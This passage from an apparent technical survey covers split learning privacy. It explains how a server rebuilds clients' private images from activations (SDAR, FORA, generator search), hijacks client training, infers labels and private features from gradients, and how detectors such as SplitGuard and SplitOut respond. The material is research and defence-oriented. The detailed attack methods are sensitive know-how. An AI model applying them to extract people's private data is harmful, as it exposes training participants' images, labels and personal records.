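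The decoder $D$ gets a similar treatment. It learns from the server's images, for which the right answer is known, and a second discriminator $q_2$ checks whether its output for the client's activations looks like a photograph:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(D(\tilde f(x_a)),\, x_a\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log q_2\big(D(z)\big)$$

In vanilla split learning the server also has the private labels, so it gives them to the decoder and both discriminators as an extra input.

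Zhu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half between client and server and cut a ResNet-20 at "level 7", after seven of its nine blocks. The client then holds 15 of the 20 layers and, in the standard design, sends 4,096 numbers per image, as many as in the ResNet-18 example. SDAR's MSE was 0.0212, 63% lower than PCAT's 0.0568 in the same test. A blank picture has an MSE of 0.063, so PCAT recovered almost nothing at this depth, while SDAR removed about two-thirds of the error.

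Most of the improvement comes from comparing the activations. Removing the first discriminator raised the MSE to 0.0579, roughly PCAT's level. Removing the second raised it only to 0.0234, and withholding the labels from the discriminators and decoder raised it to 0.0229. The attack therefore works mainly by making the surrogate behave like the client, and much less by making the decoder produce convincing images.

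The attack loses little accuracy when the server knows less. The error rose to 0.0258 with a surrogate of a different architecture, for which the server needs to know only the sizes of the client's input and output. With auxiliary data only 5% as large as the private set, it was 0.0297. The extra computing is modest. On half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a training step at level 7 took 0.174 seconds with SDAR, against 0.132 with PCAT. In SDAR's pseudocode, the server returns the gradient to the client before it starts on the attack, so a client would not detect the extra work by timing the reply to each batch.

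The server still needs labelled images from the same domain, and it cannot use images of classes outside the client's task. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a passive attack could work with unlabelled images alone.

### Using public images without labels

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduces the feature-oriented reconstruction attack (FORA), in which the server has no access to the client's architecture, weights or data and does not use its own half of the network. The server has only the activations it receives and unlabelled public images of the same general kind as the client's data. The attack builds on the observation that networks of the same design, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, concentrate on different areas of a face. The paper calls this a network's "representation preference", and FORA tries to copy the client network's preference from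 the activations.

Like SDAR, FORA uses a discriminator to make the surrogate's activations resemble the client's. It adds a second comparison, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(a,b)$ be a function that is large when two sets of activations are alike. If $a$ and $a'$ come from the surrogate and $z$ and $z'$ from the client, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,z).$$

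The first two terms measure how alike the activations are within each group, and the last term measures how alike they are across the groups. With a suitable $k$, the result is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. FORA's $k$ is a weighted mixture of several functions, because a single one may miss differences much finer or coarser than its own scale.

The server trains the surrogate on these two comparisons throughout split learning. When training ends, it runs the public images through the surrogate, trains a decoder on the outputs, and applies the decoder to the activations the client sent in the last pass.

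Two different functions can produce outputs with the same distribution. For example, a surrogate that encoded the mirror image of every photograph would pass both comparisons if the public photographs were as likely to face left as right. The decoder would then return every private picture reversed. Convolutional layers make this mistake unlikely because each output depends mostly on the area of the image beneath it, so the left side of the picture stays on the left of the grid. This suggests that the attack depends on the surrogate and client having roughly similar structures, even though the server doesn't need to know the client's exact layers.

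The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, as the private data and 10,000 faces from FFHQ, another public collection, as the auxiliary data. The target was a ResNet-18, and the surrogate had a different architecture. Reconstructions were scored by PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is a logarithmic form of MSE. For pixels between 0 and 1 it equals $-10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}$, so higher is better and a gain of 10 means a tenfold lower error. At the second of four cuts, FORA scored 17.11, PCAT 12.05 and UnSplit 8.70, which correspond to errors of roughly 0.02, 0.06 and 0.13. The comparison favoured PCAT in one respect, because it could use 10% of the private images and FORA had none.

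They also checked whether the surrogate had come to behave like the client. On CIFAR-10, also at the second cut, they fed images to both and measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.810 for FORA, 0.592 for PCAT and 0.200 for UnSplit, which matches their order by picture quality.

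FORA shows that activations and public images can be enough to rebuild the input without the server part, at least at early cuts. The server part may matter more at late cuts. At the last of the four CIFAR-10 cuts, FORA's SSIM was 0.030, lower than PCAT's 0.121, though both are far too low to be useful. SDAR, which uses both the activations and the server part, still produced recognisable images with 15 layers on the client's side. However, FORA and SDAR have not been compared on the same network, and neither paper tests the same attack with and without the server part, so the server part's contribution at late cuts is still unclear.

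Zhu and colleagues point out that all of these attacks need some knowledge of the client's model or data. UnSplit needs the model's architecture, while SDAR and FORA can work without it but need images similar to the client's. Zhu and colleagues think recovering the input without either kind of knowledge would be very hard, perhaps impossible, but few server operators would know that little.

### Searching inside an image generator

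More recent work has returned to the first approach, searching for an input that gives the right activations, but with a much stronger prior. The attacker adjusts the input of a generator, a network that has learned to turn random numbers into realistic photographs, rather than the pixels of an image. If the generator was trained on faces, the result will look like a face. GLASS was the first attack to use a GAN's generator this way. However, a generator can produce only certain faces, and the person in the private photograph may not be among them.

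Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, loosen that restriction by adjusting the generator's internal activations as well as its input. They call the method progressive feature optimization, and it works on StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator:

1. Draw many random inputs and adjust them until the resulting faces produce roughly the right cut-layer activations. The best one is the starting point.
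2. Convert it into the generator's internal description of the image, called the style vector, and adjust that in the same way.
3. Take the output of the generator's first block as a list of free numbers. Adjust these and the style vector together, so that the finished image matches the activations more closely.
4. Pass the result to the next block and do the same with its output, up to the end of the generator.

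The early blocks determine the overall look of the image and the later ones the fine detail, so the reconstruction goes from coarse to fine. At each block the attacker keeps the sum of the absolute changes to the numbers (the $\ell_1$ distance) below a fixed limit. Without the limit, the search could push the numbers to values that the generator doesn't normally produce, and the picture would stop looking like a face.

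Qiu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on 64×64-pixel CelebA faces, using a generator trained on photographs of other people. At the earliest cut, their attack reached a PSNR of 33.1 dB, against 29.3 for GLASS and 24.1 for He and colleagues' search with total variation. The typical pixel error was about 2% of the brightness range, against 6% for He and colleagues' search. At the latest cut, the scores were 21.8, 20.3 and 14.1, so the lead over both older attacks narrowed. Most of the gain over a plain generator search came from working through the generator's blocks. Removing that stage lowered the PSNR at the earliest cut to 28.3, while removing only the limit on changes lowered it to 32.2.

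The attacker in this test has the client's weights, and training is finished, so the network's activations for a given image no longer change. Qiu and colleagues also tested an attacker who can query the client part but not see inside it. That attacker's search cannot use gradients, and its PSNR at the earliest cut was 19.3. Both attackers have more access than an ordinary split learning server, which lacks the client's weights and cannot send queries. The method is also slow, taking up to 20,000 adjustments per image.

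A good surrogate could close part of the gap, because the server can see its weights. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that searching a StyleGAN with FORA's surrogate in place of the client part gave better faces than FORA's decoder alone. The same substitution would let a passive server use progressive feature optimization, though how well this would work depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate copied the client incorrectly, the search would lead to the wrong face, and the error would not be obvious because the generator draws only plausible faces.

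Liu and colleagues list other recent attacks, including an improved version of PCAT and MAERA, which starts only after the model has converged and the client part has stopped changing. For language models, *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes EIA, which searches for words whose hidden states match those the client sent, and BiSR, which combines the activations with the gradients that come back across the cut.

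## What do the gradients add?

In vanilla split learning, the server learns nothing new from the gradients it returns, because it calculates them from the activations, the labels and its own weights. However, sending them lets the server control what the client's part of the model learns. In other arrangements, the party that holds the labels sends the gradients to one that doesn't, which also leaks information about the labels.

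### Training the client to give its data away

A passive server has to take the client part as it is and train a surrogate to imitate it. The feature-space hijacking attack, which Pasquini and colleagues introduced, works the other way round. The server designs an encoder that is easy to invert and trains the client to imitate that. It drops the agreed task and replaces its part of the model with three networks of its own:

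- The pilot encoder, $\tilde f$, turns an image into as many numbers as the client sends per image.
- The inverse network, $\tilde f^{-1}$, turns those numbers back into an image.
- The discriminator, $D$, estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the pilot encoder and not from the client.

If $x_a$ is a public image and $x$ a private one, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pilot}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(x_a)),\, x_a\big)$$

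$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\big(1-D(\tilde f(x_a))\big) + \log D\big(f(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{client}} = \log\big(1-D(f(x))\big)$$

The first loss trains the pilot encoder and the inverse network together, so that the inverse network can reconstruct an image from the pilot encoder's activations. The second trains the discriminator to tell the pilot encoder's activations from the client's. The third falls as the discriminator mistakes the client's activations for the pilot encoder's. When a batch arrives, the server updates its own three networks, computes the gradient of the third loss with respect to the client's activations, and sends the client that gradient instead of the real one. If the client's activations were mostly larger than the pilot encoder's, for example, the discriminator would learn to associate large values with the client, and the gradient would push the client towards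 smaller ones. Eventually the two sets of activations look alike, and the inverse network can decode both.

The server does not need to know the client's architecture, only how many numbers the client sends per image, because the client backpropagates the gradient through its own layers. It does not need to know the task either, since none of the three losses uses labels or predictions. It does need public images of the same general kind as the private ones, but these can be unlabelled.

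As with FORA, matching the two sets of activations doesn't guarantee that the two networks encode each image in the same way. Pasquini and colleagues made a close match easier by keeping the pilot encoder small, which gives the client a smooth function to copy, and by making the discriminator the deepest of the three networks.

The attack took roughly 1,000 training steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) and 3,000 on CelebA. With batches of 64 images, 1,000 steps is just over one pass through MNIST, while ordinary training often makes dozens. The server could also prolong training, because the clients rely on it to report the validation error. The attack still worked with public faces from a different collection and at all four cut depths tested.

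U-shaped split learning does not prevent this attack. Instead of passing back the gradient from the client's last layers, the server sends its forged gradient to the client's first layers. It also trains a second network on the activations, as an honest server would, and feeds that network's output to the client's last layers. The client therefore sees its loss fall as expected while the forged gradient trains its first layers for the attack.

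A server can infer a single fact about each person by replacing the inverse network with a classifier. Pasquini and colleagues trained one to tell men from women in face photographs, and it was right more than 90% of the time after fewer training steps than a full reconstruction needs.

Controlling the client improves the server's image reconstructions less than one might expect. Cihangiroglu and colleagues note that SDAR, a passive attack, matches the hijacking attack's reconstructions. Hijacking requires less knowledge, since SDAR needs labelled images for the client's own task, but the server risks being caught.

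Clients can misuse gradients too. Pasquini and colleagues let one client in a U-shaped system train a generator to produce images of a class that only other clients hold. The attacker runs the generated images through the whole network, labels them with the target class and backpropagates to the generator. It multiplies the gradient by 0.00001 before sending it to the server, so that the server's weights hardly change in response to the fake images, and multiplies the gradient it gets back by 100,000. This restores the gradient to its full size because the gradient the server returns is proportional to the one it receives. With ten honest clients and 10,000 steps, the generator learned to produce typical digits and faces, but not particular records.

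### Can the client notice?

A split learning client holds only part of the network, so unlike a federated learning client, it can't test the whole network on its own data without asking the server for predictions. A hijacking server can return predictions from a separate model that it trains honestly.

The client might instead train a small classifier on its own activations and look for poor accuracy. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021, *SplitGuard*) tried this against a server that trained on random labels. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 28.88% accuracy, compared with 28.26% after honest training. The test would be even less useful against a hijacker, whose attack depends on activations detailed enough to rebuild the image, and therefore to classify it.

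One detection method uses the fact that a hijacking server's loss ignores the labels. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server's gradients for that batch should be larger than usual and point in a different direction, because they push the network away from what it has learned. A hijacker's gradients should look the same as they do for any other batch. The client combines the differences in size and direction into a score, and discards the updates from the random batches so that they don't harm its own layers.

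SplitGuard caught the hijack in all 100 runs on each of four datasets. False alarms were less common when the client waited longer. Under the most cautious rule, the client wrongly accused an honest server in 2% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100, but needed about two-thirds of the first pass through the data to decide. Under the fastest rule, it needed only about a tenth of the pass, but the false alarm rates rose to 20% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100. Honest training produces less distinctive gradients while the model is still bad at its task, which explains why the harder datasets gave more false alarms.

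Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) soon defeated SplitGuard with an attack called SplitSpy, described in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*. In SplitSpy, the server trains an honest copy of the model alongside the hijack. Examples with random labels produce large prediction errors in that copy, so the server can pick them out and return honest-looking gradients for them. Liu and colleagues still describe SplitGuard as a representative defence in their 2026 survey.

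Fu and colleagues' Gradients Scrutinizer detects hijacking without sending fake data, so the server has none to detect. In honest training, the gradients for two cat images should be more similar than those for a cat and a lorry, whereas in a hijack the labels make no difference. The client measures the gap between same-label and different-label similarities, how much their ranges overlap and how smoothly they change over time. With checks starting at step 50 and a ten-step window, the method detected the hijack at step 59 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. By then the server's CIFAR-10 reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.086, compared with 0.701 when the attack was not stopped.

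They also tried four ways of getting past their own check. The server mixed 80% honest gradient with 20% false, made its discriminator favour the correct label, alternated ten honest steps with ten false ones, or supplied the labels to its encoder. The check caught all four. The mixture would have been useful to an attacker if undetected, since it still reached an SSIM of 0.434 on CIFAR-10 without the check. Detection got worse with batches of 16 images and with an uneven version of MNIST. The check also depends on class labels, so a client that predicts a continuous value such as blood pressure could not use it in this form.

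*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this dependence by having the client collect its own examples of honest gradients. The client trains the entire network by itself on about 1% of its data, which is seven batches for CIFAR-10, and then uses a standard outlier detector to compare the server's gradients with those examples. Honest gradients lie closer together than hijacking gradients. The detector caught every run of the basic hijack and of SplitSpy, usually after the first ten batches. It raised a false alarm in 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, and both rates fell to zero when the client used more data. The client needs at least a rough idea of the server's architecture, and has to do a little of the training it wanted to leave to the server.

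SplitOut states that none of the three methods covers a server that trains honestly for several passes and then begins the hijack. An honest gradient from late in training may look like an outlier to a detector that learned from early ones, so running the detector for longer could produce false alarms. The evidence is also limited to attacks that align the client's activations with a pilot encoder, because nobody had published another kind.

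Even if a client detects a hijacking attack and stops training, the server keeps the activations it has already received. At 64 images per batch, a client that stops at step 59 has sent the activations of 3,776 images, and the server can still try a passive attack on those.

### How a gradient reveals a label

Suppose that a network predicts whether a patient has a disease, and that the part after the cut is a single linear layer with weights $w$. It turns the activations $z$ into a probability $p$ through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot z})$. The label $y$ is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without. The usual log loss is

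$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

and its gradient with respect to the activations is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = (p-y)\,w.$$

If the network gives a patient a 0.3 probability of having the disease, the gradient is $-0.7w$ if the patient has it and $+0.3w$ if not. With $w = (2, -1)$, these are $(-1.4,\ 0.7)$ and $(0.6,\ -0.3)$, which point in opposite directions.

The same is true for any prediction, since $p$ always lies between 0 and 1. The gradient points along $-w$ for every patient with the disease and along $+w$ for every patient without it. Whoever receives the gradients can therefore sort the patients into two groups without knowing $w$ or $p$. They can tell which group has the disease if they know one patient's diagnosis, or that fewer than half of the patients have the disease.

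Who can use this depends on which way the gradient travels:

| Arrangement | Gradient goes from | What the receiver can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, one client with images and labels | Server to client | Nothing new, because the client supplied the labels |
| Two parties, one with inputs and one with labels | Label holder to input holder | The other party's labels |
| U-shaped | Client's last layers to server | The client's labels |

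The two-party arrangement is common in advertising. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a media platform that knows what its users read and a company that knows which of them bought its product. The platform runs the layers up to the cut, and the company runs the rest. Here the platform is the attacker and tries to learn who bought the product, whereas in image reconstruction the attacker runs the later layers and tries to recover the inputs.

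The U-shaped case is more awkward for split learning, because that form exists to keep the labels from the server.

### Attacks on labels

Li and colleagues tested two simple ways to guess a label from a gradient. The first uses the gradient's length. In the example, the positive gradient is more than twice as long as the negative one because the network's prediction is further from the right answer for the positive. This is typical when positives are rare, as buyers are among people who click on advertisements. The second compares the gradient's direction with that of a known positive's gradient.

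A method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On Criteo, a set of advertising records, the AUC from gradient length alone stayed above 0.9 in the first 500 training steps, and the AUC from gradient direction was 1 throughout.

Li and colleagues' network had more than one layer after the cut, so $w$ was replaced by a vector that differs between examples. The direction attack still works if those vectors all point in broadly the same direction, and in their measurements they did. They attribute this to non-decreasing activation functions, but such functions don't guarantee it. For example, two ReLU units can compute $\max(0, z) + \max(0, -z)$, which is the absolute value of $z$, and its slope is $+1$ for positive $z$ and $-1$ for negative $z$. Networks tend to show this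 alignment in practice, but a receiver cannot count on it.

With more than two classes, the gradient for a linear server part is a weighted sum of one vector per class. Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for lorry. If it is a cat, the gradient is

$$-0.5\,w_{\text{cat}} + 0.3\,w_{\text{dog}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{lorry}},$$

and if it is a dog, the first two weights become $+0.5$ and $-0.7$. Only the true class has a negative weight, so images of one class tend to have similar gradients, and a receiver can group them with an ordinary clustering method. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) reports close to 100% accuracy for this on six datasets, at different cut layers, stages of training and batch sizes.

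Clustering does not use everything the attacker knows. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, also consider an attacker who holds the inputs, and who saves each set of activations with the gradient that came back. The attacker then sets up a surrogate for the label holder's layers and gives every image a made-up label, both of which it can adjust. It replays the training and searches for the surrogate and labels that minimise, on average over the images,

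$$\lVert \nabla_z L - \nabla_z L' \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{H(y',p')}{H(P_y)} \;+\; \lambda_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_y \,\Vert\, P_{y'}\big).$$

The first term is the mismatch between the real gradient and the replayed one. In the second, $H(y',p')$ is the cross-entropy between the made-up label $y'$ and the surrogate's prediction $p'$. It is small when both put most of their probability on the same class. The third compares the class proportions among the made-up labels, $P_{y'}$, with the true proportions, $P_y$, which the attacker has to know or estimate. The attacker cannot check the recovered labels, so it repeats the search up to 500 times with different settings and keeps the result with the smallest gradient mismatch.

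After ten passes through CIFAR-10, this attack recovered 99.53% of the labels, 32 percentage points more than the next best attack. The score is the share of images placed in the right group. When classes are equally common, the attacker still needs one known example per class to tell which label belongs to each group. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 30.65% after one pass to 94.38% after ten, because the label holder's layers change less late in training and a single surrogate fits them better.

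The two extra terms matter most when the problem is hard. Removing them reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 20.38% but barely changed it on CIFAR-10. UnSplit's label attack relies on the gradient mismatch alone. Kariyappa and Qureshi got 10.99% accuracy with it on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing.

ExPLoit is weaker when the label holder runs more of the network. Its accuracy was 94.38% when the label holder had two fully connected layers, but 65.74% when it also held three of the network's residual blocks. The attacker used the same small surrogate both times, so a better-matched one might recover some of the lost accuracy.

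Kariyappa and Qureshi also added noise to the gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, enough noise to reduce label recovery by 51.8% lowered test accuracy by 2.26%. On CIFAR-10, enough noise to reduce label recovery by 79% lowered test accuracy by 38%, which is too much for most uses.

For a language model the labels are the client's text, so label leakage in the U-shaped form can expose the client's documents. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) describes attacks in which the server searches for the sequence of words whose gradient most closely matches the one it received. It proposes misleading this search by having the client compute the gradient from a loss that leaves out some of the words, then randomise the gradient's length and direction.

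### Recovering private features by trial

In the arrangements so far, labels are the only private data that enter the network after the cut. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) studies an arrangement where private features enter there too. The server runs the first and larger part of the model on information it already has, such as product descriptions, and sends the activations to the user's device. The device combines them with private features such as age or marital status, runs the last few layers, computes the loss and returns the gradient. The server also knows the device's weights, which is plausible if it distributes that part of the model.

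In the EXACT attack, the server knows everything that determines the gradient except the private features and the label. It lists every possible combination of them, computes the gradient each would have produced, and picks the combination whose gradient is closest to the one it received.

That list can be short. In the Adult Income dataset, taken from US census records, gender, race, relationship, marital status and the label have 2, 5, 6, 7 and 2 possible values, which makes 840 combinations. At 20 milliseconds each, trying them all takes 16.8 seconds per person.

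Qiu and colleagues scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. They compared EXACT with a nearest-neighbour guess from the server's own activations, to show how much of the leak came from the gradient:

| Adult Income feature | EXACT | Guess without the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.998 | 0.773 |
| Race | 0.988 | 0.279 |
| Relationship | 0.995 | 0.292 |
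| Marital status | 0.991 | 0.257 |
| Label (income above $50,000) | 1 | 0.523 |

The people in this test were not in the training data. The features scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on a set of bank marketing records, and between 0.80 and 0.90 on advertising data from the shopping site Taobao. The attack recovered every label in all three.

The gradient reveals a feature only to the extent that the device's layers use it. Qiu and colleagues added a 12-value feature to the Taobao model that did not improve its predictions. EXACT scored 0.06 on that feature, and its score for age fell from 0.83 to 0.69. This was presumably because many wrong combinations now gave nearly the same gradient as the right one.

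More features also make the attack harder. When all seven categorical features of the Adult data were private, the score fell to 0.25 for race and 0.32 for education, although it was still perfect for the label. Searching the roughly 1.8 million combinations takes about ten hours per person at 20 milliseconds per combination. Guess and check is infeasible for a photograph, which has too many possible values to list.

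EXACT also needs a precise gradient. When the server took a vote among the five closest matches instead of using only the closest, the score for race dropped from 0.99 to 0.24. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels made 10% of the recovered labels wrong but left the private features as exposed as before.

Clipping each gradient to half its length and adding a little noise was far more effective. The score for gender fell to 0.37, below the score for guessing without the gradient, while the model's AUC stayed at 0.89. This result may overstate the defence's strength. The noise added to each number was only about 1% of the clipped length, and EXACT compares whole gradients by distance, so halving their length could be enough to prevent a match. Clipping would not affect an attacker who compared the gradients' directions instead.

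## Do the attacks work across datasets, models and tasks?

An attack can carry over to a new setting in two senses. The attacker may rerun the same method against a new client, training a new surrogate and decoder each time, or may train them on one image dataset and use them on private images from another. Many experiments split a single dataset between client and server, which tests only the first sense. A real server has to find its own images, so it also matters how far they can differ from the client's.

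### Running the same method on a new target

Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR, their passive attack, on four photo datasets, training it separately for each. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, Tiny ImageNet has 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes, and STL-10 has 96×96-pixel images in ten classes. The server always held as many images as the client, from the same dataset. The table compares SDAR's mean squared error with those of two older passive attacks for a ResNet-20 cut after seven of its nine blocks.

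| Private images | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0220 | 0.0430 | 0.0720 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0300 | 0.0484 | 0.0786 |
| STL-10 | 0.0340 | 0.0747 | 0.0698 |

UnSplit's error on CIFAR-10 is about what a blank image would score, so its column roughly shows the error of an attack that recovers nothing. SDAR's error was less than half of that on all four datasets, although it was 60% higher on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10. PCAT did worse than UnSplit on STL-10. Testing only PCAT and UnSplit might have suggested that STL-10 images were safe behind this cut, even though SDAR could still recover a good deal of them.

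SDAR was also less accurate on PlainNet-20, a ResNet-20 without skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Its error was 0.0350 on CIFAR-10, 0.0301 on CIFAR-100 and 0.0419 on Tiny ImageNet, 37% to 65% higher than on ResNet-20. Zhu and colleagues think skip connections help detail from the image reach the cut.

SDAR also has a version for U-shaped split learning. The server trains a second surrogate to stand in for the client's last layers, and randomly relabels some of its own images, typically 20%, so that the surrogate doesn't memorise them. On CIFAR-10 at the same cut, the reconstruction error stayed below 0.025 and the server correctly guessed over 98% of the private labels.

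FORA, which uses unlabelled public images, worked against a MobileNet (a network designed for phones) trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA faces. At the second cut, its SSIM was 0.830 on CIFAR-10 and 0.476 on CelebA. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports similar scores when the attacker built the surrogate from VGG, ResNet or DenseNet blocks, three common designs for image networks.

Most of these images are tiny. Qiu and colleagues at Tsinghua tried progressive feature optimization, their search inside an image generator, on 224×224-pixel CelebA faces and a ResNet-152, a much deeper relative of ResNet-18. With a generator trained on FFHQ, the PSNR at the earliest cut was 21.6, compared with 31.9 for 64×64 faces and a ResNet-18. That is roughly a tenfold rise in squared pixel error, but we can't tell from this experiment what caused it because the image size, the network and its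 task all changed. On FaceScrub, another set of celebrity faces, the PSNR was 23.0.

Qiu and colleagues found CLIP-RN50 the hardest target. They suspect this is because CLIP models learn a broader task, matching pictures with captions. At the earliest cut, the PSNR was only 16.0, but the SSIM was 0.825, compared with 0.711 for the ResNet-152 on CelebA, and the LPIPS was also better. Perhaps the attack recovered the faces but got the overall brightness or colour wrong, which lowers PSNR sharply. The generator and the target were trained on the same collection, which made the CLIP test easier in one respect.

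The attack was much weaker on ordinary objects than on faces. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, it reached a PSNR of 16.8 and an SSIM of 0.362 at the earliest cut, compared with 33.1 and 0.945 on CelebA faces with a well-matched generator. A likely cause is that the generator provides a weaker prior for CINIC-10, because it has to cover ships, frogs and lorries from every angle, while faces all have much the same layout.

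### Heart signals, tables and generated pictures

A few studies go beyond classifying images. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving Training?*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to detect abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms. The split network was as accurate as the undivided one, at 98.9%, but some of its activations visibly followed the shape of the raw heartbeat. A one-dimensional filter slides along the signal in time and its output keeps the same order, so a server may be able to read part of the signal without any decoder. The researchers measured how closely the activations resembled the signals, which is weaker evidence than a reconstruction attack on many patients would be.

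For tables of personal records, the main evidence is EXACT, a gradient-matching attack by Qiu and colleagues. They varied the widths of the two hidden layers on the user's device from 256 and 128 units down to 32 and 16, and the results hardly changed. On the Adult Income data, the F1 score for race stayed between 0.969 and 0.988, and the attack recovered every label at every size. Training with many devices, each holding 16 records, gave similar results.

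The number of private features mattered more. With up to four private features, every score was about 0.99 or higher, but the score for race was 0.77 with five and 0.46 with six. EXACT needs no auxiliary data, so a mismatch between auxiliary and private data can't weaken it. But because it works from gradients, its success on three datasets is weak evidence about whether activations would reveal a table's contents.

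*Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies a model that draws pictures from text prompts. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a user's photographs of one subject, such as a pet, so that it learns to draw that subject from only a few examples. Because fine-tuning starts from a public model, the server has a close copy of the client part from the beginning and doesn't need to train a surrogate.

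The server searched for an image whose activations in the public model matched the client's, and used filler text in place of the client's unknown prompt. The reconstructions looked about as good as those made with the client's current weights, because fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights. They tended to be worse when the real prompt was longer, since the filler then resembled it less. Wang and colleagues tried this on a toy duck, a dog and two public figures, with 4 to 20 photographs of each, and judged these results mainly by eye.

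### When the attacker trains on the wrong images

SDAR and FORA both match the distribution of the surrogate's activations to that of the client's, which is the wrong goal if the server's images are distributed differently from the client's. Suppose a tenth of the client's images are handwritten zeros and the server has only other digits. To match the client exactly, the surrogate would have to give a tenth of the server's images the activations that the client gives zeros, and the decoder would then reconstruct a private zero as some other digit. The error is usually smaller in practice because real networks never match perfectly and convolutional ones can't rearrange an image freely.

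The next table gives each attack's scores with closely matched auxiliary images and with less suitable ones. The last column converts the two scores into an approximate ratio of pixel errors, so 2.0 means the error doubled.

| Attack and private images | Better auxiliary images | Worse auxiliary images | Growth in pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORA, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | CINIC-10 | 1.1 |
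| FORA, CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, all classes | CINIC-10, vehicles only | 1.5 |
| FORA, CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, all classes | CINIC-10, animals only | 2.4 |
| FORA, CelebA | CelebA test set | FFHQ | 2.8 |
| Progressive feature optimization, CelebA, earliest cut | Other CelebA faces | FFHQ | 1.3 |
| Progressive feature optimization, CelebA, latest cut | Other CelebA faces | FFHQ | 2.0 |
| SDAR, CIFAR-100 | All 100 classes | 90 classes | 1.5 |

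FORA's reconstructions got worse when the server's face images came from a different dataset, and by more than when its images lacked some object categories. Its SSIM on CelebA was 0.777 when the server used CelebA's own test images and 0.476 when it used FFHQ. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face datasets differ in how their makers chose and aligned the images. If alignment is the main problem, a server could crop its images in several ways and keep whichever crop gives the most convincing faces. Replacing CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10 was a milder test because both have the same ten classes.

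Cutting the auxiliary set to a fifth (1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CelebA) also lowered the attack's reconstruction quality only slightly. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since 5,000 pictures of animals alone were much less useful. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* attributes this to vehicles being more varied than animals, which gives the surrogate more to learn from.

With progressive feature optimization, a generator trained on poorly matched faces lowered reconstruction quality by 1.2 dB at the earliest cut, 2.5 dB at the middle one and 2.9 dB at the latest. Later activations determine less of the image, so the generator supplies more of the detail.

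SDAR's error barely rose when Zhu and colleagues removed five of the 100 classes from the server's images, but it rose from 0.0220 to 0.0329 when they removed ten. If only the reconstructions of private images from those ten classes had worsened, their average error would have been about 0.13, nearly twice UnSplit's, so reconstructions from the other 90 classes probably worsened too. The five runs also varied far more than usual, so part of the rise may come from one or two bad runs.

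SDAR's auxiliary images always came from the same collection as the private ones in these tests, whereas a real server would have to use images from a different collection.

Attacks can also become less accurate when clients hold different data. Zhu and colleagues divided the classes of Tiny ImageNet among several clients who took turns training. The attack's error was 0.0300 with one client, 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten. They attribute the rise to the clients pulling the shared model in different directions, and note that a server knows which client sent each batch and could collect suitable images for each client.

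### Hijacking with mismatched images

The feature-space hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues trains the client to imitate an encoder chosen by the server, so the client's activations have to fit the server's images. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA using UTKFace as the public collection, and then the reverse. UTKFace covers ages from 0 to 116 and several ethnicities, while CelebA consists mostly of white adults. In both directions, the reconstruction error was almost the same as with matching images. When CelebA was the only public collection, the server still reconstructed infants and greyscale photographs, which CelebA doesn't contain.

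Pasquini and colleagues then removed one digit at a time from the server's copy of MNIST and ran an attack for each of the ten digits. The server rebuilt the missing digit only slightly less accurately than the others, except for zero, where the gap was larger but the reconstructions were still recognisable. Most digits share strokes, and they suggest that the server reconstructs the missing one by interpolating between the digits it has seen.

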